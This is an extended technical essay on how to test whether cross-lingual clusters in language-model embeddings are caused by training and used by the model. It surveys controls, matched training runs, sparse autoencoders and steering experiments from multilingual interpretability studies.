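Suppose a researcher trains a model on English–Spanish translations, runs k-means on its sentence embeddings, and gets a football cluster and a cooking cluster with both languages in each. These clusters don't show that training on translations caused the grouping, because the model might have grouped the sentences this way without it. To find out, the researcher needs to compare the model with one that is as similar as possible but wasn't trained on the translations.

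### Other explanations for mixed clusters

Shared words and script are the simplest alternative explanation for the shared clusters, since strings such as "Nadal" and "1998" can group sentences from the two languages before the model has learned much about either.

Different languages also tend to use related words together. In both English and Spanish, the words for "goal" and "referee" tend to occur in the same sentences, so a model could arrange topics in much the same pattern for each language without connecting the two languages.

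The starting model may already have grouped sentences by topic before the researcher trained it further, even if it is called an "English model". Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, found signs of concepts shared across languages in OLMo-2 7B, whose training corpus is nominally English. They suspect that the corpus accidentally includes other languages.

The test data can also produce shared clusters. Spanish sentences translated from English keep some of the original's surface form, so they may be easier to match to the English than sentences originally written in Spanish. The test data may also resemble the training data so closely that the result doesn't apply to other text.

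| Explanation | Controls | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words or script | Bag-of-words baseline, untrained model, disjoint vocabularies | The baseline or untrained model gives mixed clusters, or they disappear when the vocabularies are disjoint |
| Similar structure | Separately trained one-language models, shuffled translation pairs in training | The languages match as well without joint training or correct pairs |
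| Aligned starting model | The same model before training | The clusters were just as mixed before |
| Unrepresentative test data | Text originally written in each language, held-out languages and topics | The mixing is much weaker on the new data |

### Running the controls

Comparing the model before and after cross-lingual training shows whether translations share a cluster more often afterward. Both versions need the same sentences, layer, pooling, scaling and range of $k$. Because the sentences are the same, translated test data can't by itself explain a difference between the two versions. Any further training can change the embeddings, however, so a useful control is another copy of the original model trained on an equal amount of text without the ingredient under study. For a claim about training on translations, the control text would be of the same kind and in the same languages,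 but unpaired.

**An untrained model** has the same architecture and tokenizer but random weights. A token that occurs in both languages still gets the same starting vector in each, so the untrained model can group sentences by shared strings, and perhaps by length. Repeating the test with several random initialisations shows how much the result varies.

**A bag-of-words baseline** replaces each embedding with a count of the sentence's words. "The final was in 1998" shares two of its five words with "La final fue en 1998" (cosine similarity 0.4) and three with "The recipe was in French" (0.6). Word counts tend to separate languages because function words such as "the" are so common. A stricter version counts only words that occur in both languages. If it produces the same mixed clusters as the model, shared words may be enough to explain them.

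Shuffling translation pairs at test time shows how often sentences would share a cluster by chance. Each mismatched sentence should have the same topic as the true translation and a similar length, since otherwise the true pairs might share clusters more often because of topic or length rather than meaning. Shuffling the pairs during training tests whether the correct pairing mattered. This suits methods that simply place two sentences side by side, but a contrastive method would learn the wrong matches, so unpaired text is a fairer comparison there.

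**Disjoint vocabularies** usually require training a new model. With an existing model, one can instead choose languages in different scripts and remove digits, web addresses and names in Latin letters. English and Thai are a good pair for showing that a model mixes languages because their scripts differ, though the same difference makes them a poor pair for showing that it separates languages.

Researchers can test whether the effect extends beyond the training examples by holding out languages or topics. Mousi and colleagues' translation fine-tuning used only French and English, but it also improved the alignment of German and Spanish clusters. To hold out a topic, one could remove all sports text from the translation data and then check whether sports sentences still form a mixed-language cluster.

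How strong a claim the result supports depends on which models the researcher compared:

| Comparison | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| One trained model, tested once | The model groups these sentences in this way |
| A trained and an untrained model | Training of some kind produced the grouping |
| Checkpoints (saved copies) from one training run | The grouping appeared at a certain stage of that run |
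| One model before and after further training | The further training changed the grouping |
| Matched runs that differ in one ingredient, with several random seeds | That ingredient caused the difference |

### Fake English

Early experiments used an artificial language to remove shared words. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, made "Fake-English" by adding a large constant to the Unicode number of every character in English text. The result has the grammar and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any real text. They trained BERT models on real or fake English together with Spanish, Hindi or Russian. They then used only English examples to teach each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

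With fake English, accuracy fell by 1.4 points in Spanish (from 72.3% to 70.9%), 0.7 points in Russian and 0.5 points in Hindi. Guessing would give about 33%, so the models transferred well without any shared words.

Word order mattered more. When the researchers scrambled the training sentences as thoroughly as their method allowed, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% in Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi. When they replaced the Spanish sentences with random words drawn at their normal frequencies, Spanish accuracy fell to 35.4%. But a model trained on scrambled text may also understand each language less well, so weaker links between the languages may not explain all of the drop.

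Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, got a similar result with real languages, pairing English with French, Russian or Chinese. Removing all shared vocabulary lowered scores on the same task by 1.1 points on average, while giving each language its own copy of the first six of eight layers lowered them by 22.6. They conclude that shared parameters matter most. However, they froze the separate layers when training the model on the task, so only two layers could adapt, which may explain some of the drop.

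Both studies measured transfer, which can stay high despite a large offset between the languages' embeddings because a classifier can ignore that offset. Kallini and colleagues examined the embeddings themselves and found a much larger role for shared vocabulary. So k-means might well separate two languages that share no vocabulary, even if transfer between them is barely reduced.

In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) tested sentence embeddings from a very small BERT. They trained it on a simplified English New Testament and a copy with 2,048 added to every token ID, which served as a second language. With mean pooling at layer 8, a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language was its copy 97% of the time. At layer 0, where the vectors contain no context, the figure was 16%. Layer 0 is close to a bag-of-words baseline, so the gap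 suggests that most of the matching depended on what the later layers had learned. An untrained model scored 0%.

The untrained model also showed that one test was flawed. It scored 0.97 out of 1 at matching individual words between a sentence and its copy, because a word and its counterpart were always at the same position and both languages used the same position vectors. With separate position vectors, its score fell to 0.02. Without the untrained model for comparison, a trained model's perfect score would have looked like evidence of learning.

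Dufter and Schütze then changed the training text. When the two languages came from different halves of the text, so that no sentence appeared in both, matching at layer 8 fell from 97% to 50%. When they reversed the word order of every fake-English sentence, it fell to 1%. The model trained on reversed sentences predicted missing words about as well as the original, so worse language modeling is unlikely to explain the drop. The comparisons used matched runs with five random seeds each, so they are good evidence that similar word order and content caused the matching in this setting. But the models had under a million parameters and were trained on only 17,000 sentences per language.

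### Models trained separately

Zhou and colleagues tested whether joint training is needed. They used the Goldfish models, each trained on a single language, and compared all 36 pairs of nine languages. For each pair, they gave one model a set of sentences and the other model the translations, then used CKA to measure how similar the distances between sentences were in the two models. They then shuffled the translations and measured again.

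| Models | Correct translations | Shuffled translations |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 36 pairs, four corpora | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Five models of about 1 billion parameters from different research groups, ten pairs | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Similarity was higher between related languages, such as English and German (0.82), than between Chinese and Arabic (0.64). An audit found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' training text, so accidental mixing is unlikely to explain much of the similarity.

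Shuffling also breaks matches in length, numbers and names, so part of the gap could come from surface form. Repeating the comparison with a pair of untrained models would measure that part. Surface form probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the similarity rose steadily as the training text for each language grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

K-means on the unrotated vectors would still very probably return one cluster per language. CKA ignores rotations, so it can be high for separately trained models even though their axes are unrelated. When Zhou and colleagues compared the vectors directly, a sentence's nearest neighbour was its translation only 0.2% of the time, which is about chance level for roughly 1,000 candidates. After they fitted a rotation on other translation pairs, the figure rose to 88.7%.

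Similar structure can therefore explain why two languages have matching patterns, but not why those patterns are in the same part of the embedding space. Joint training is one possible explanation for that. A high CKA score in a multilingual model is poor evidence that joint training had an effect, and mixed-language clusters in the raw embeddings are better evidence.

### Matched training runs

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether training on a second language changes how a model represents English. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. After aligning two models using 3,000 common English words, they compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white.

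A bilingual model can't match an English-only model in both the amount of English and the total amount of training, because the second language takes up training steps of its own. The researchers therefore matched each in turn. The last two columns show the median difference between bilingual and English-only models, minus the average difference between English-only models with different random seeds:

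| Matched on | English-only steps | Bilingual steps | Same English documents | Different English documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.53 | 0.32 |

All four medians are above zero, so bilingual models differed from English-only ones by more than a change of seed would explain. The figures are larger for matched total training, probably because the English-only models had seen twice as much English.

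Adding a second language changed how the model arranged English concepts. This supports a causal claim about English, but doesn't establish what a k-means test would need, that training caused English and French sentences to share clusters. Each bilingual condition also had only one seed, and the controls don't identify which property of the second language caused the change. Training models on English plus scrambled text in the other language could test whether that text has to be meaningful.

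#### Ancient Egyptian

In *Semantic Alignment across Ancient Egyptian Language Stages via Normalization-Aware Multitask Learning*, Huang (2026) varied the training task instead. The model learned from about 222,000 sentences in four forms of Egyptian: Hieroglyphic, Demotic, and the Sahidic and Bohairic dialects of Coptic. The baseline only predicted missing words. Other versions also translated into English, predicted missing words in an Egyptian sentence and its English translation together, or labelled parts of speech.

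The baseline's word embeddings formed four separate groups on a t-SNE map, one for each form of the language. Training on all the tasks still left most words grouped with others from the same form. So training one model on several languages doesn't guarantee mixed clusters, even when the languages are related.

Adding translation still had an effect, though the map hardly showed it. Huang tested whether a word lay closer to its true counterpart than to a random word, and adding translation generally improved the results most. Because the corpus, tokenizer and architecture stayed the same, this supports the claim that the translation task caused the improvement. Huang acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much of the gain depended on English as a common third language.

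Words with the same spelling in two closely related forms scored almost perfectly even in the baseline. Including many of them in a test would have made any kind of training look successful, so Huang reports words with different spellings separately. Huang also separates Egyptian–English pairs that had occurred together in a training example from pairs that hadn't. The first group scored only slightly better, which suggests the model had learned more than a list of pairs.

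#### Translations or ordinary text

Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *From Unaligned to Aligned*, compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after further training. One copy of each trained on 5 million tokens of TED talks with translations into many languages, and another on 5 million tokens of unrelated multilingual text. The retrieval rows give the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour in another language was the translation:

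| Measure | Before | After unrelated text | After translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, Llama | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| CKA, Qwen | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Retrieval, Llama | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Retrieval, Qwen | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Most of the similarity existed before the further training, so a reader who saw only the last column would wrongly attribute all of it to the translations.

The improvement in the last column isn't necessarily due to the pairing of translations either. The test sentences came from the same TED collection as the translations, while the unrelated text came from elsewhere, so training on TED talks could have helped. A better control would also use TED talks but give each language different ones, much as Dufter and Schütze did with halves of the New Testament. Shen and colleagues also tested languages left out of training. The models trained on translations did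 better there too, but this test measured translation quality, not the positions of the embeddings.

### When sharing appears during training

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, examined checkpoints of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, from step 1,000 to step 400,000. For each language and each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they found the 500 neurons whose activity best predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. They then counted how many of these neurons two languages shared.

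The overlap between the sets of 500 best neurons was small at first and grew to about one sixth during training. Two random sets of 500 would overlap by less than 1%, since the model has on the order of 100,000 neurons. Most of the sharing developed in layers 10 to 17 of 24. In the untrained model, the best neurons were concentrated in the first layer, where they could respond only to particular words.

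The sentences in other languages were machine translations from English, which may have raised the overlap. For example, if the translations kept the name of a Japanese city, a neuron that responds only to that name could predict which sentences are about earthquakes in every language. But the test sentences were the same at every checkpoint, so translation alone can't explain the growth in overlap.

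Riemenschneider and Frank argue that limited capacity forces a model to merge its separate representations. A single training run can't test this, because capacity doesn't change during the run. Dufter and Schütze compared two model sizes, and their overall score for sharing was 0.70 for the small model and 0.58 for the large one, but they also used a different learning rate for each.

Körner and colleagues studied 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. They took the model's hidden state for a word such as "mill", averaged it over several language pairs, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word. If the model then wrote the output language's word for "mill", the averaged state must have contained information the model could use in that language. For most language pairs, this worked about as well as ordinary translation or better, from early in training.

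This seems to conflict with the gradual merging in BLOOM, but the studies used different measures and differ in what they count as "early". EuroLLM's first available checkpoint comes after about 48 billion of its 4 trillion training tokens, so a phase with separate representations could have ended before then.

The last tenth of EuroLLM's training shows why checkpoints are weak evidence about causes. The developers added translations between many languages, where most had previously been to or from English. Ordinary translation then improved, especially for languages with less data, such as Estonian and Finnish. But the developers had also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% at the same point. Inserting a hidden state intervenes on a finished checkpoint but doesn't vary its training, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes.

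### Universal and cultural questions

The choice of test sentences can also determine whether training appears to have worked. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) further trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with three methods. MIST uses translated instructions and answers. CLO uses the same material and also teaches the model to prefer an answer in the language of the question. MidAlign directly brings the representations of translations closer together in a middle layer.

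The researchers then examined the models with two sets of questions in several languages. One set covers academic subjects, where the answer should be the same in every language, and the other covers everyday customs, where it should depend on the language. After training, two-dimensional maps showed the languages merging at layer 20 of 48 on the academic questions. On the questions about customs, the languages stayed largely separate at that layer, even in the most strongly aligned models, and began to merge only in deeper layers.

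A researcher who tested layer 20 with only one of these sets could conclude that the training had merged the languages or that it had failed, depending on which set they used. The maps are weaker evidence than scored clusters. The two sets also differ in subject and style, as well as in whether the answers are local. A k-means test could reduce these differences by using short questions of the same form, such as "How many sides does a triangle have?" and "How many days does a wedding last?"

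Merging also reduced accuracy on the cultural questions. Averaged over six languages, CLO lowered it by 3.4 points, while raising accuracy on the academic questions by 1.9. MIST lost the least on the cultural questions but gained only 0.9 points on the academic ones. Since both methods used the same translated material, the training objective probably explains much of the difference between them. The material may also have contributed to the losses, because it began as English conversations and could have carried assumptions from English-speaking cultures into every language. All three methods made the models more likely to choose answers associated with the United States or Britain when the question was in another language.

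Mixed-language clusters don't require complete merging, which would be a poor goal. A model that gave "What is the emergency number?" identical vectors in Spanish and English would have no basis for answering 112 in one case and 911 in the other.

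## Whether the model uses what the clusters show

Suppose k-means has returned mixed-language clusters about football and cooking, and the controls show that training produced them. To conclude that the model has a semantic feature for football, we also need to show that the grouping reflects something the model uses in its computation. The clusters alone can't show this. Sentences about football share words and contexts, and any network that passes this information along will produce vectors that group by it, whether or not the grouping affects the output. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, call structure that the model doesn't use a "vestigial byproduct" of training.

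If the next part of the network depends on an embedding $e$ only through the product $We$, where $W$ is a weight matrix, then moving $e$ along a direction $d$ changes that product by $Wd$. When $Wd$ is zero, the move has no effect on later computation, even if $d$ accounts for most of the distance between sentences and k-means splits along it. A direction with very little variance can have a large effect if $W$ amplifies it. K-means depends only on the embeddings, so it can't distinguish these cases. Probes have the same limitation, as do correlations between sharing and transfer, which don't establish causation.

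Researchers can get better evidence by changing the vectors and checking whether the model's output changes as predicted. But they first have to decide what to change, and k-means may not find the right units.

### One cluster or several features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, write this as

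$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant vector and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error. "Sparse" means that for any one vector, nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero.

K-means describes a vector in a similar but much more restricted way:

$$x = c_{r(x)} + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $c_{r(x)}$ is the centroid of the cluster containing $x$. The dictionary consists of the $k$ centroids, and exactly one is active for each $x$, always with strength 1. $\varphi$ is the total squared length of the errors. An SAE that allowed only one active feature would be almost the same, except that the feature's strength could vary.

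This restriction matters for a sentence such as "¿Quién ganó el partido?", which has several features. An SAE can represent each feature separately, whereas k-means needs a cluster for every combination. Covering the 205 language varieties and seven topics of SIB-200 would take 1,435 clusters but only 212 features. If k-means returns an English football cluster and a Spanish football cluster, we can't tell from the assignments whether the model has one football feature or two.

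The differences between centroids can suggest whether two languages share a feature. In the first version of the eight sentences, going from cooking to football means adding $(0, 4, 0)$ in both languages, as we would expect if they share a football feature. In the example where the English sentences lay at $(\pm 2, 0)$ and the Spanish ones at $(0, \pm 2)$, the two differences are $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, which are at right angles. Comparing these differences distinguishes the two datasets even when both give four single-language clusters with one topic each, and it adds little computation to any k-means study.

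Some methods fall between the two. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains SAEs with only 5 to 50 features on sentence activations and treats this as a form of clustering. A researcher could set the limit on active features per sentence to one, then raise it to see whether language and topic separate.

SAEs involve arbitrary choices too. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) varied the penalty that keeps features sparse and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend to suggest a natural setting. The paper takes this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the vectors. Brinkmann and colleagues add that SAEs recover only features that the model represents as directions.

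#### How much one cluster can explain

An informal comparison tested how much explained variance is lost when only one feature can be active at a time, as in k-means. It used 512-dimensional token vectors from two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and gave k-means as many clusters as the SAEs had features (about 4,000 or 16,000). K-means explained 72–87% of the variance, while the better SAEs often explained more than 90%. In a similar test on GPT-2, k-means with 3,072 clusters explained 87%, and an SAE with 32 active features explained 95%.

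One reading is that the vectors really fall into groups, and SAEs do well partly by exploiting this. If so, an SAE's high score is poor evidence that vectors are sums of features, and a cluster describes a token fairly well.

Another reading is that explained variance is a weak test, because thousands of centroids can cover a space that contains no groups. How well they can cover it depends on the number of dimensions. If the vectors formed a Gaussian cloud spread evenly over 512 dimensions, information theory implies that 16,000 centroids could explain less than 4% of the variance of new vectors. If nearly all the variance lay equally in 12 directions, the limit would be about 80%. The 72–87% explained variance therefore shows that the variance is concentrated in some way, but anisotropy alone might produce that result. A quick run on random data gave 70–85%, although nobody had checked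 its code. The covariance-matched Gaussian check described earlier would be a better comparison.

I think the second reading is safer for multilingual work, because the unexplained variation may be what matters. In the second version of the eight sentences, four clusters explain 93% of the variation, and the remaining 7% is language. The comparison also used thousands of clusters of single tokens, so the percentage is weak evidence about seven clusters of sentences.

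### Scoring features by language

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked directly for language-specific and multilingual features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of the MLP (the block of neurons in each layer) instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, a feature found at one layer can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later layers. These features therefore approximate steps in the model's computation, which partly answers the objection about leftover structure.

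To score a feature $f$, they count the text sequences in each language $l$ in which it is active, $A_l(f)$, and convert the counts to shares. The score is the entropy of the shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For five languages:

$$p_l(f)=\frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'}A_{l'}(f)},\qquad H(f)=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

This is the mixing score $m_r$ calculated for a feature instead of a cluster, so 0 means the feature activates on only one language and 1 means it activates on all five equally. Harrasse and colleagues calculate it both on the 100 sequences that activate the feature most and on 600,000 sequences split equally among English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese.

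For example, suppose 40 of a feature's top 100 sequences are English, 40 are French and 20 are German. The entropy is $-(0.4\ln 0.4+0.4\ln 0.4+0.2\ln 0.2)=1.055$, and dividing by $\ln 5=1.609$ gives a score of 0.66.

Intermediate scores are ambiguous. A feature split equally between English and French scores 0.43, but so does one that is 83% English with the rest spread evenly over the other four languages. A high score doesn't show that a feature is semantic, since a feature that responds to commas could score 1.

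Harrasse and colleagues trained four 12-layer models on text that was between 20% and 90% English. In all four, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower near the output. A model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't require English or any other dominant language. The researchers call the pattern an architectural property, but that may be too strong because their four-layer models didn't show it.

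The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, the model in which Martins and Dunn found that sentences were nearest their own language's centroid at every layer they examined. The two findings are compatible. Harrasse and colleagues found a small number of features that are active on 50–100% of the tokens in their language. Mean pooling largely preserves these features, so they could give each language its own region even if most features were multilingual. But Harrasse and colleagues found them mainly in late layers, so these features explain the separation in late layers better than in middle layers.

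Experiments tested whether the late features control the output language by setting one language's features to zero and adding another's, at strengths taken from a translated prompt. The correct word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of possible next words. Making it the top choice usually required changing other features or trying several strengths, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

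### Interventions on shared representations

Brinkmann and colleagues studied grammatical properties such as plural and past tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of each model and trained a probe for each property in each of up to 23 languages. For each probe, they kept the 32 features that they estimated affected it most. For some properties, the languages shared about half of these features.

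Next they removed every feature that was in the top 32 for at least two languages. In Llama-3, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, which is close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 67%, so a small set of features contained most of the information. A useful further control would remove equally influential features that matter in only one language.

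This experiment shows that the probes depend on shared features. The researchers added the probes, so it doesn't show that the model itself depends on those features. LASA's safety classifier doesn't show this either.

Their translation experiment is better evidence. While the model translated between English, German and French, the researchers raised a single feature far above its normal value. This often changed the gender, number or tense of the translation and rarely changed its other properties. For example, raising a feature for feminine gender changed the start of a German sentence from "Er wurde" ("He was") to "Sie wurde" ("She was"). For some properties, raising one feature was often not enough, and some attempts produced nonsense. The researchers also noticed that features with a large effect on a probe didn't always have a similar effect on the text.

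#### Steering with English words

Wu and colleagues tested whether English words could influence text in other languages. They took the difference between Llama-3's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at an intermediate layer, and added it while the model continued Spanish or Chinese texts. If the languages share a representation of sentiment, this should work about as well as using the Spanish or Chinese words. The table gives the average sentiment of the continuations, where higher is more positive:

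| Text | Words used for steering | Towards negative | No steering | Towards positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.175 |
| Spanish | English | 0.139 | 0.143 | 0.159 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.152 | 0.178 | 0.153 |
| Chinese | English | 0.161 | 0.178 | 0.179 |

The English words moved sentiment in the intended direction all four times, but by at most 0.017. The standard deviation across ten random seeds was between 0.022 and 0.040, so these effects are hard to distinguish from noise. Chinese words intended to make Chinese text more positive made it more negative. Wu and colleagues describe the steering as consistently successful, which seems to overstate the results.

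Their results for other kinds of input are much stronger. Adding the difference between the output vectors for "start" and "end" changed up to 67% of 159 calls to a Python function from one argument to two. In another test, a model saw two colours, and the researchers replaced the hidden states for one of them with vectors derived from the name of a third. The model then named both the new colour and the untouched one correctly in more than 80% of cases at the best layer. Requiring both answers ruled out that the change just made the model repeat the new word. These tests support a space shared by English and code or images, but they don't directly show one shared by different languages.

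#### Neurons that move sentences between regions

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* proposes that particular neurons move a sentence from its language's region into a shared one, and later back again. Each neuron adds a fixed vector $v$ to the hidden state, multiplied by its current activation $\alpha$. The study scores a neuron by how much this addition moves the hidden states of $n$ sentences towards a chosen centroid $C$:

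$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\cos(h_k+\alpha_k v,\;C)-\cos(h_k,\;C)\Big]$$

For movement into the shared region, $C$ is the average over English sentences and their translations. The researchers switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in the first 20 layers of Llama-3-8B, which are 0.2% of the total. English sentences were then hardly more similar to their Japanese and Korean translations than to unrelated sentences in those languages, though some difference remained for Dutch and Italian. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

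They also tested question answering, using questions that the model had originally answered fairly well. F1 measures the overlap between the words of the given and correct answers, from 0 to 1:

| Language | Original F1 | Change with transfer neurons off | Change with random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
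| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

The neurons clearly matter for answering questions. If they matter because they move sentences into the shared region, it is odd that Dutch and Italian lost the most accuracy, since both start close to English and have the least distance to move. The intervention may therefore have disrupted other functions of these neurons. The random neurons are also a rather easy comparison, because neurons that move a hidden state a long way towards a centroid probably make larger contributions than average. It would be fairer to choose random neurons whose contributions are of similar size.

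### Evidence for language-specific processing

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) argue in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* that models often answer from language-specific regions instead of a shared one. They gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions in many languages and used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state to see which words that state is closest to. They compared the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of their English translations.

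In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English answers were more probable. In Gemma 2 27B, the answers in the question's language became more probable from layer 22. Languages for which a model favoured the native wording tended to have lower accuracy and agree less with other languages, though less consistently in larger models. These are correlations across languages, so differences in the amount of training text could explain part of them.

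Their intervention is more informative. For each language, they averaged the difference between the hidden states for 50 questions in English and in that language, which gives the difference between the two language centroids. Adding two or three times this vector at an early layer of Gemma 2 2B made its answers more accurate and more consistent with its English ones, while subtracting it did the opposite. The vector therefore affects which answer the model chooses, as well as the language it writes in. The effect was weaker in larger models, and in Qwen 2.5 32B consistency sometimes improved while accuracy fell.

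Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, seem to disagree with Lim and colleagues about Gemma 2 27B. Of the four models they studied, it had the strongest tendency to represent a word in English before writing it in another language. But they counted the cases where the English word appeared at all in the intermediate layers, while Lim and colleagues compared its probability with that of the native word. An English word can appear at one layer and still be less probable than the native word at later ones.

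Schut and colleagues also steered models towards 72 topic words and found that vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from the output language. If the shared space were language-neutral, both should work about equally well. They conclude that the models make key decisions in a space close to English. Another possibility is that the English vectors are less noisy because the models have learned English best.

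Another of their experiments tested whether language and content add together. If the hidden state for "the capital of Canada" is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for English, and the Dutch version has the same Ottawa part, then a mixture of the two should still contain all of it:

$$\alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch prompt}}+(1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English prompt}} = h_{\text{Ottawa}}+\alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}}+(1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}}$$

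With such mixtures, accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, while the language of the answer could change. So a model can use a shared fact and language-specific information at the same time, and evidence that it uses one isn't evidence against its using the other. Several features describe facts like these better than a single cluster does.

### Moving sentences between centroids

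A k-means study could test its clusters by moving sentence embeddings from one centroid to another. Researchers have already done something similar for language.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used PCA on thousands of translation pairs and picked the component that best separated two languages at each layer. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding five times the average gap between English and Chinese along this axis at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese. Adding a random vector of the same length made 2.7% of them Chinese, so the effect came from the direction rather than from disturbing the model. Steering worked in seven models from four families, but the best layers varied between models and language pairs.

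Removing the axis, by setting a sentence's position on it to the average, left the output about 89% Chinese in the early and middle layers, as before. At the last layer, the share fell to 17.6%. So adding a vector along a direction can switch the output language even at a layer where the output doesn't depend on that direction, perhaps because the same information is also available elsewhere.

The content partly survived these changes. On 200 easy science questions, accuracy was 92.0% without steering and 80.5% with moderate steering towards Chinese. Much of the loss came from answers in an invalid format, since accuracy among valid answers was 92.5%. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers, so the language can switch successfully even when the content is completely lost.

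*The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* shifted hidden states directly along the difference between language centroids. In a model that describes images, a shift of about 0.3% of the hidden state's length, applied at layers 14 to 27, switched every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese answer to English. The answers still mentioned about 54% of the objects in the images. A reverse shift at layers 29 to 39 restored the original language in 70–100% of answers, but those answers mentioned only about 8% of the objects. None of the five strengths tested restored both the language and the content. The later shift could change the wording but not undo what the layers in between had already computed.

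There is less evidence for clusters of other kinds. The clustering of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tokens used in the decoy test included two patching examples. Replacing the last token's vector after "import java" with the centroid for "org" made the model continue as if it had read "org". This suggests that a centroid can carry usable information, but two examples without random controls are only preliminary evidence.

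#### A test for a k-means study

The full test would cover language and topic together. Suppose k-means has returned the four combinations of English, Spanish, football and cooking:

1. Fit the clusters on half of the sentences, keeping all translations of a sentence in the same half.
2. Choose a starting cluster $a$ and a target cluster $b$, and calculate $\delta=c_b-c_a$ before any scaling to length one.
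3. Write down how the output should change.
4. Take new sentences from cluster $a$, add $\delta$ to their hidden states at the layer used for clustering, and let the model continue the text.
5. Repeat without a shift, and with many random directions of the same length as $\delta$.
6. Score the language, topic and fluency of the output without knowing which shift produced it.

With mean pooling, adding $\delta$ to every token moves the sentence embedding by exactly $\delta$. With last-token pooling, only the last token should move. In the first version of the eight sentences, the shift from English football to Spanish football is $(-6, 0, 0)$. It moves the English question from $(3, 2, 1)$ to $(-3, 2, 1)$, the position of its Spanish translation. Replacing the vector with the Spanish football centroid would put it at $(-3, 2, 0)$ and lose the information that the sentence was a question, so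 a shift is usually better.

| Shift | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| An English football sentence, moved by the difference from English football to Spanish football | Spanish, still about football |
| A Spanish football sentence, moved by the difference from Spanish football to Spanish cooking | Spanish, now about cooking |
| A Spanish football sentence, moved by the difference from English football to English cooking | Spanish, now about cooking |

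The third shift is the most useful because it tests whether the two languages share a topic feature. If it changes the topic about as often as the second shift does, the model can use the English difference in Spanish. If only the second shift changes the topic, the model probably represents the topics separately in each language, even if both sets of clusters look equally clean.

Random directions are a necessary but weak control. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any particular direction, so it barely moves a sentence along the few directions in which real sentences vary. A stronger control is to divide the sentences at random into groups of the same size as the clusters, take the difference between two of their centroids, and scale it to the length of $\delta$. This shift follows the natural variation of the embeddings but has no consistent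 meaning.

The size of the shift also matters. At its original length, $\delta$ moves a typical sentence into the target cluster, but five times that length may move it far outside anything the model normally produces, so it is best to start small and report fluency at every size. For language, *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions (2025)* suggests changing only the dimensions where the languages' means differ most.

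A negative result is harder to interpret, because the shift may be applied at too late a layer to affect the content, or other tokens may still carry the original information. A decoder-only model also never computes a mean-pooled embedding during normal use, so clusters of these embeddings may summarise information that the model uses only token by token. It would help separate these explanations to repeat the shift at several layers, and to remove the component along $\delta$ as well as adding it.

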